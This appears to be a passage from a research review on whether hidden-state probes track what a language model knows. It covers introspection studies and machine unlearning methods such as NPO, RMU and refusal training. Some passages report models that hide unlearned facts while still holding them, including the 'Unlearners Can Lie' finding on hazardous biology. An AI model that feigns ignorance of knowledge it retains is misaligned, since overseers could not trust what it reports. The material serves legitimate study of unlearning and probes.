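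Beyond that single example, articles raised the average prediction across TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more. The researchers suggest this is because the answer is easier to find in a short article. The predictor therefore responds to more than the difficulty of the bare question, even though its training included no articles.

However, this result provides little evidence about stored knowledge. To answer from an article, the model only has to find the relevant words in its input, whereas answering from memory requires it to retrieve the fact from its weights. An external predictor that received the same prompt would probably raise its score too, because it would also see the article. Fine-tuning, by contrast, teaches the fact to only one model and doesn't change the input.

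Putting the new facts in the prompt avoids the drift caused by changing the weights, and control texts are easy to add. Kadavath and colleagues added several kinds of hint to mathematical word problems. Good hints raised the predicted chance of a correct answer, and longer portions of them generally raised it more. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower predictions than good ones but still partly misled the predictor. Hints written for a different problem lowered the prediction, so the rise wasn't just a response to a longer prompt. The trivia questions lacked a control article about the same subject that didn't contain the answer.

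Slocum and colleagues found that persuasive prompts and fine-tuning both made standard truth probes classify most of the study's false claims as true. When a second model challenged the claims in a debate, the prompted model often abandoned them, but the fine-tuned model usually did not. Similar probe readings can therefore come from information that the model holds in quite different ways, which is another reason to distinguish context from stored knowledge.

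### Predicting changed behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test that used a model's verbal predictions and examined behaviour instead of knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character of its response to a prompt. They then changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour.

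On new prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Results were similar for GPT-4 and weaker for GPT-3.5. The predictions therefore partly followed the change, even though the model had not been trained to update them. They were still far from reliable, since many matched neither behaviour.

Binder and colleagues did not test whether another model with the same training data would change in the same way on new prompts in this experiment. They argue that this is unlikely, which is plausible. But training on Claude's responses may have made some answers more common in general, and GPT-4o could have learned this pattern without any access to its own states. A second model, trained on the same self-prediction data and then on the same Claude responses, would be equivalent to an external probe.

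They made that kind of comparison before changing the behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, compared with 36.6% for Llama. On average, the models were about 15 percentage points more accurate at predicting themselves than at being predicted by the other model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that differences between two models can produce such an advantage without introspection. Testing in both directions rules out a simple difference in ability as the explanation, but not every difference in how the models process a prompt.

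The advantage may come from self-simulation, where the model internally works out what it would answer and then reads off the property. Singh and colleagues accept this as privileged access but not as evidence that the model represents its own states. Self-simulation also has limits. The models in *Looking Inward* failed to predict features of long responses, and Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user's follow-up challenge.

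Later papers reach different conclusions about self-knowledge, perhaps partly because they test different things. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, or how they tend to respond. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that deployed models lack self-knowledge. It distinguishes simulating a single output from describing a general tendency, such as how often the model agrees with a certain kind of statement.

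Predicting correctness is harder than predicting behaviour in one respect. A model can predict its own answer by simulating itself, but whether that answer is right depends on the world. If the model has learned a false birthplace for Ilse Varnholt's real counterpart, even a perfect simulation will confidently produce the wrong town.

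## Removing facts and rereading the probe

An experimenter can also reverse the intervention by training the model to forget facts it knows. A frozen probe that tracks the model's knowledge should then give lower scores to questions about those facts and roughly the same scores as before to other questions.

No published study seems to have applied a pre-generation correctness probe before and after unlearning or editing particular facts. Unlike teaching new facts, removing them has the problem that a model can stop giving an answer without losing the fact behind it.

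### What unlearning does to the hidden states

Most unlearning methods combine training that weakens the target facts with training that preserves everything else. They differ in how they weaken those facts, and therefore in how they change the probe's input.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the target answer less probable. There is no limit on how far this can go, so prolonged training can ruin the model. Because the objective depends only on the output, the hidden state at the end of the question may change a lot or hardly at all.

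Negative preference optimisation (NPO) limits the pressure by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, write the loss as

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + e^(βΔ))

where Δ is the log-probability of the target answer in the current model minus that in the frozen copy, and β sets how sharply the penalty changes. Once the answer is much less likely than it was in the copy, the loss is close to zero and the push fades. NPO also leaves open which layers will change.

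Representation misdirection (RMU) disturbs the hidden states directly. At a chosen layer, it pushes the states for the target text towards c · u, where u is a random direction and c a fixed length, and holds the states for other text in place. If the push succeeded completely, the simple probe from the start of the report would give every targeted question the same score:

score = (c · u − μ) · w / ‖w‖

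This score doesn't depend on what the model knew. If it happens to be low, the probe's scores will fall on the removed facts and stay level elsewhere, even if the probe reads only difficulty. A probe that reads knowledge should show the same pattern, so RMU is a poor choice for this experiment when the probe reads the disturbed layer or a later one.

Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to the target questions. The hidden state may then encode the coming refusal. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found very low probe scores on questions that a model declined, so the score of a probe like theirs could fall even if the model still stores the fact.

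### Suppressed or erased

If the model no longer gives the answer but the probe's score stays high, the probe may be insensitive to the change, or it may be correctly reading knowledge that the model still holds. The same two explanations are possible for KEEN's scores, which stayed level after accidental forgetting.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a language model's hidden state can contain a fact that has no effect on the model's output. The model's last step turns the hidden state into one score per token, and only the differences between these scores affect the output. If a fact moves the hidden state in a direction that raises every token's score equally, the differences stay the same, so the output contains no information about the fact.

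The proof shows that such hiding is possible, but not that real methods cause it. To look for evidence that they do, the researchers trained a decoder at each layer to produce the forgotten answers, using some of the target questions for training and others for testing. In one example, a Llama-2-7B model unlearned with NPO gave 2004 as the year of a party, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. A decoder could get a single year right by chance, so its results should be compared with those of the same decoder on a model that never learned the facts.

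Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models that certainly still contain the removed facts. Kaleem trained two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on the birth cities of 108 invented people, then used NPO to make them unlearn 48 of the cities. In some runs the lower layers were frozen, so the hidden states in those layers stayed the same as before unlearning. These models gave the unlearned answers about as rarely as a model that had never been trained on them. But linear probes trained to identify the city distinguished the unlearned models from the never-trained ones with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91.

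Kaleem's probes predict the answer rather than whether the model will be correct. In the same setup, a correctness probe that reads any of the frozen layers must give exactly the same score after the facts are removed, even though the model now gets the questions wrong. A useful test therefore has to read layers above the frozen ones.

The table lists the possible outcomes for a removed fact. A fact is "recoverable" if another measure still detects it, such as a decoder, a multiple-choice question or unusually fast relearning.

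| Answer | Probe score | Fact recoverable | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Falls | No | The probe may track knowledge, but lost familiarity, a learned refusal or general damage could also lower the score |
| Lost | Falls | Yes | The probe follows the coming answer or refusal rather than stored knowledge, or the training scrambled its input |
| Lost | Level | No | The probe does not register the loss and probably reads difficulty or familiarity |
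| Lost | Level | Yes | The probe reads surviving knowledge, or is blind to the change |
| Kept | Falls | Yes | Training moved the hidden state without removing the fact |
| Kept | Level | Yes | Unlearning failed, so there is no test |

A "no" in the third column only means that the attempts at recovery failed, and a stronger attempt might succeed.

A probe's score can fall even though the model still gives the answer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) took one layer of a small model and removed the direction that a memorisation probe reads there. The probe's signal at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the memorised passages, and their log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116 nats.

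### How much usually survives

Kaleem also tested ordinary unlearning, with no frozen layers. One measure was relearning, for which Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and recorded how much its accuracy rose on the other half. The AUROCs compare the 48 forgotten people in an unlearned model with the same people in a model that was never taught about them.

After RMU on Qwen3, the probes scored 0.50 to 0.54, as they would if the facts were gone, but relearning scored 0.82. Kaleem reports the same conflict between probes and relearning for NPO, but the evidence is weaker. Relearning scored 0.58 to 0.61 and the last-layer probes 0.57 to 0.62. With 48 people per model, the standard error is about 0.06, so neither result is clearly different from chance. The conflict appears mainly on a second scale, which divides each average by the distance between the taught and never-taught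 models. Kaleem warns that this scale is unstable for relearning when those two models are close.

All the unlearned models also gave the correct city a far lower probability than a never-taught model did. On GPT-2, the city's average log-probability was −9.0 nats in the never-taught model and −33 to −36 after NPO. Part of this drop was general damage, since the cities of people no model had learned about also became less likely, but the probability of the forgotten cities fell further. Never having learned where someone was born would not make a model suppress the correct city. Unlearning can therefore leave a model in a state quite unlike ordinary ignorance, and a probe trained on facts the model never learned may not detect that state.

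The model's confidence can also show whether a fact was removed or only suppressed. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) uses yes-or-no questions about right and wrong answers, reasoning that a model without the fact should be uncertain about all of them. A confident "no" to the right answer may mean that the model has learned to reject it.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, extended the use of confidence to related facts. They asked models to answer "yes", "no" or "unknown" about each fact, adjusted the probabilities to match actual accuracy, and kept only the facts that the model affirmed with reasonable confidence. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 5, how easily someone could infer the target fact from what remained:

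effectiveness = average of (rating before − rating after) / rating before

A score of 1 means the target facts were completely removed, and 0 means removal had no effect. SCRUB trains Llama-3-8B to differ from its original version on the target facts and match it on other facts.

| Method, and form of the target facts | Effectiveness, target fact only | Effectiveness, with related facts | Answers about neighbouring facts unchanged |
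|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, statements | 0.181 | 0.010 | 98.9% |
| NPO, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| SCRUB, questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |

The methods usually removed facts only partially, and how much they removed varied greatly, even for one method on one model. SCRUB removed more than the other two methods and also changed most of the model's answers about neighbouring facts.

These ratings show that supporting facts survived, but not that Llama would combine them to answer the question. The surviving facts still matter for a probe experiment because a high probe score may be justified if the model can work out the answer from them. Using invented facts that don't imply one another avoids this problem.

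*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) draws a more favourable conclusion about unlearning. Dingeto's method reads the hidden states at several answer options to find which one the model recognises as correct. Recognition stayed high when models hid answers they knew, but after unlearning it fell to the level found for questions whose answers the model had never known. This agrees with Kaleem's probe results for RMU. Neither result shows that the fact is gone from the weights, and Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can bring some forgotten knowledge back.

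### The closest experiment

Hager and colleagues combined unlearning with a pre-generation correctness probe, but they trained the probe after unlearning rather than before. They wanted a probe that could recognise uncertainty when only easy questions were available for training. They first made a model worse by using gradient ascent on 11,679 science questions. They then trained a linear probe on the worsened model's hidden states for 1,000 easy questions and applied it to the original model on two sets of hard questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

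The table compares this probe with one trained on the original model. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of a correct answer and the actual success rate.

| Questions and model | AUROC, ordinary probe | AUROC, probe from unlearned model | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.597 | 0.728 | 0.546 |
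| GPQA, Phi-4 | 0.502 | 0.482 | 0.250 | 0.236 |
| GPQA, Gemma-3-12B | 0.466 | 0.493 | 0.667 | 0.620 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.558 | 0.534 | 0.565 | 0.347 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 0.636 | 0.621 | 0.106 | 0.120 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B | 0.467 | 0.554 | 0.448 | 0.399 |

Calibration improved in five of the six cases, but the average AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.55. The new probe was less overconfident but hardly better at identifying the questions the model would get wrong. It stayed well calibrated on an easy science set where the models were right more than 90% of the time, so it hadn't simply learned to lower its confidence on every science question.

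The improvement also doesn't seem to depend on losing facts. Hager and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network without removing any particular knowledge, and it reduced calibration error more than unlearning did in five of the six cases. The experiment shows that a damaged model can supply useful training examples of failure, but not whether a frozen probe responds when a model loses a particular fact.

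### Four models and invented authors

TOFU, a benchmark that Maini and colleagues released in 2024, is a good starting point for a direct test. It uses questions about 200 fictional authors, and it judges unlearning by how closely the result resembles a model trained without the facts to be removed. The test needs four models:

1. the original model, which has never seen the authors
2. the taught model, fine-tuned on all the facts
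3. the unlearned model, made from the taught one
4. the never-taught model, made from the original by the same fine-tuning without the facts to be removed.

The experimenter trains the probe on ordinary questions in the original model, freezes it, and applies it to the same author questions in all four models.

In TOFU's standard split, as *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes it, the model should forget some authors and remember the others, so it loses both its knowledge of the facts and its familiarity with the names. It would be better to remove half of the facts about every author. The never-taught model will then know the authors' names without knowing the removed facts.

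The numbers below are invented. They show the average score that each explanation predicts for the removed facts.

| What the probe reads | Original | Taught | Unlearned, fact suppressed | Unlearned, fact erased | Never taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Familiarity with the author | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Stored knowledge of the fact | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
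| Whether a correct answer is coming | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

When the probe's score stays level after unlearning, comparing it with the score in a never-taught model resolves much of the ambiguity about why. If the probe gives the removed facts 0.75 in the taught model and 0.20 in the never-taught one, its score depends on whether the model was taught those facts. A high score after unlearning is then much better evidence that the knowledge survived.

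Comparing the taught and never-taught models could separate knowledge from difficulty and familiarity without unlearning. Unlearning adds the case of a suppressed fact, which the model still holds but doesn't use in its answer. This case is useful because knowledge and correct answers usually occur together, so ordinary questions rarely show whether a probe follows knowledge or correctness. Kaleem's models with frozen lower layers would guarantee that the fact was still in the model.

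Real scores will probably fall between the extremes. Kaleem's second scale puts them in proportion:

position = (unlearned − never taught) / (taught − never taught)

A score of 0.53 in the unlearned model gives a position of (0.53 − 0.20) / (0.75 − 0.20) = 0.60. If the scores of retained facts also fell, by 0.10, general drift could explain 0.10 of the drop. Adding 0.10 back to the score gives a position of 0.78.

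Several unlearning methods are worth trying because they affect familiarity differently. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) used the directions that Ferrando and colleagues found to train models to treat a known name as unknown. They report that methods that only suppress answers leave these signs of familiarity largely intact. A familiarity probe's score should therefore fall after their method but stay fairly level after NPO.

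A first trial could take little work because public Llama-2-7B models already exist with TOFU authors unlearned by four methods. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) used these models for comparison. They follow the standard split, so a fall in the probe's score would not show whether the probe reads knowledge or familiarity, but if the score stayed level, that would justify a closer look.

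For the full test, the experimenter should train several never-taught models with different random seeds to measure how much results vary between seeds. The experimenter should also use the same criteria to decide when to stop unlearning in each model. Kaleem required accuracy of at most 15% on forgotten facts, at least 80% of the taught model's accuracy on retained facts, and a rise of no more than 20% in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Some unlearning methods never met all three conditions.

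### Damage and learned refusals

Unlearning often removes more than its target. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) looks for questions that a model answered well before unlearning and badly afterwards, even though the removed text didn't contain the answers. Only some of these questions are close to the target subject. The control questions therefore need regrading, as they do after teaching. If the model has accidentally lost a fact it was meant to keep, a lower probe score on that question is correct.

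Unlearning can do large general damage to a model. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), a Qwen model's accuracy on 60 basic questions fell from 72% to 47% after unlearning with NPO, and the model sometimes answered with names from the material it was supposed to forget. A Llama model's accuracy fell only from 78% to 72%, which is within the noise for 60 questions. When the damage is as large as it was in the Qwen model, the comparison with retained facts is essential.

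Damage from unlearning can also corrupt the correctness labels. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) shows models unlearned with NPO that answered retained TOFU questions correctly and then added invented details. A grader that checks only whether the right answer appears in the text would mark these responses correct.

A learned refusal is harder to detect because it looks like an admission of ignorance. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that a refusal-trained model often declined questions about hazardous biology but still did well on multiple-choice questions about it. They therefore asked each declined question again to see whether the refusal lasted.

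Even when a model chooses "I don't know" from a list, it may be responding to the option's position rather than its meaning. Gu and colleagues showed this by replacing the option with "I like the weather in California" in the same position. Some models trained with gradient ascent still chose it often.

The experimenter can test whether the probe's scores track refusals by training another copy of the taught model to decline questions about some of the retained facts, then confirming with multiple-choice questions that the copy still has that knowledge. If the scores fall as much on these facts as on the removed ones, the fall after unlearning is not evidence that the probe detected a loss of knowledge.
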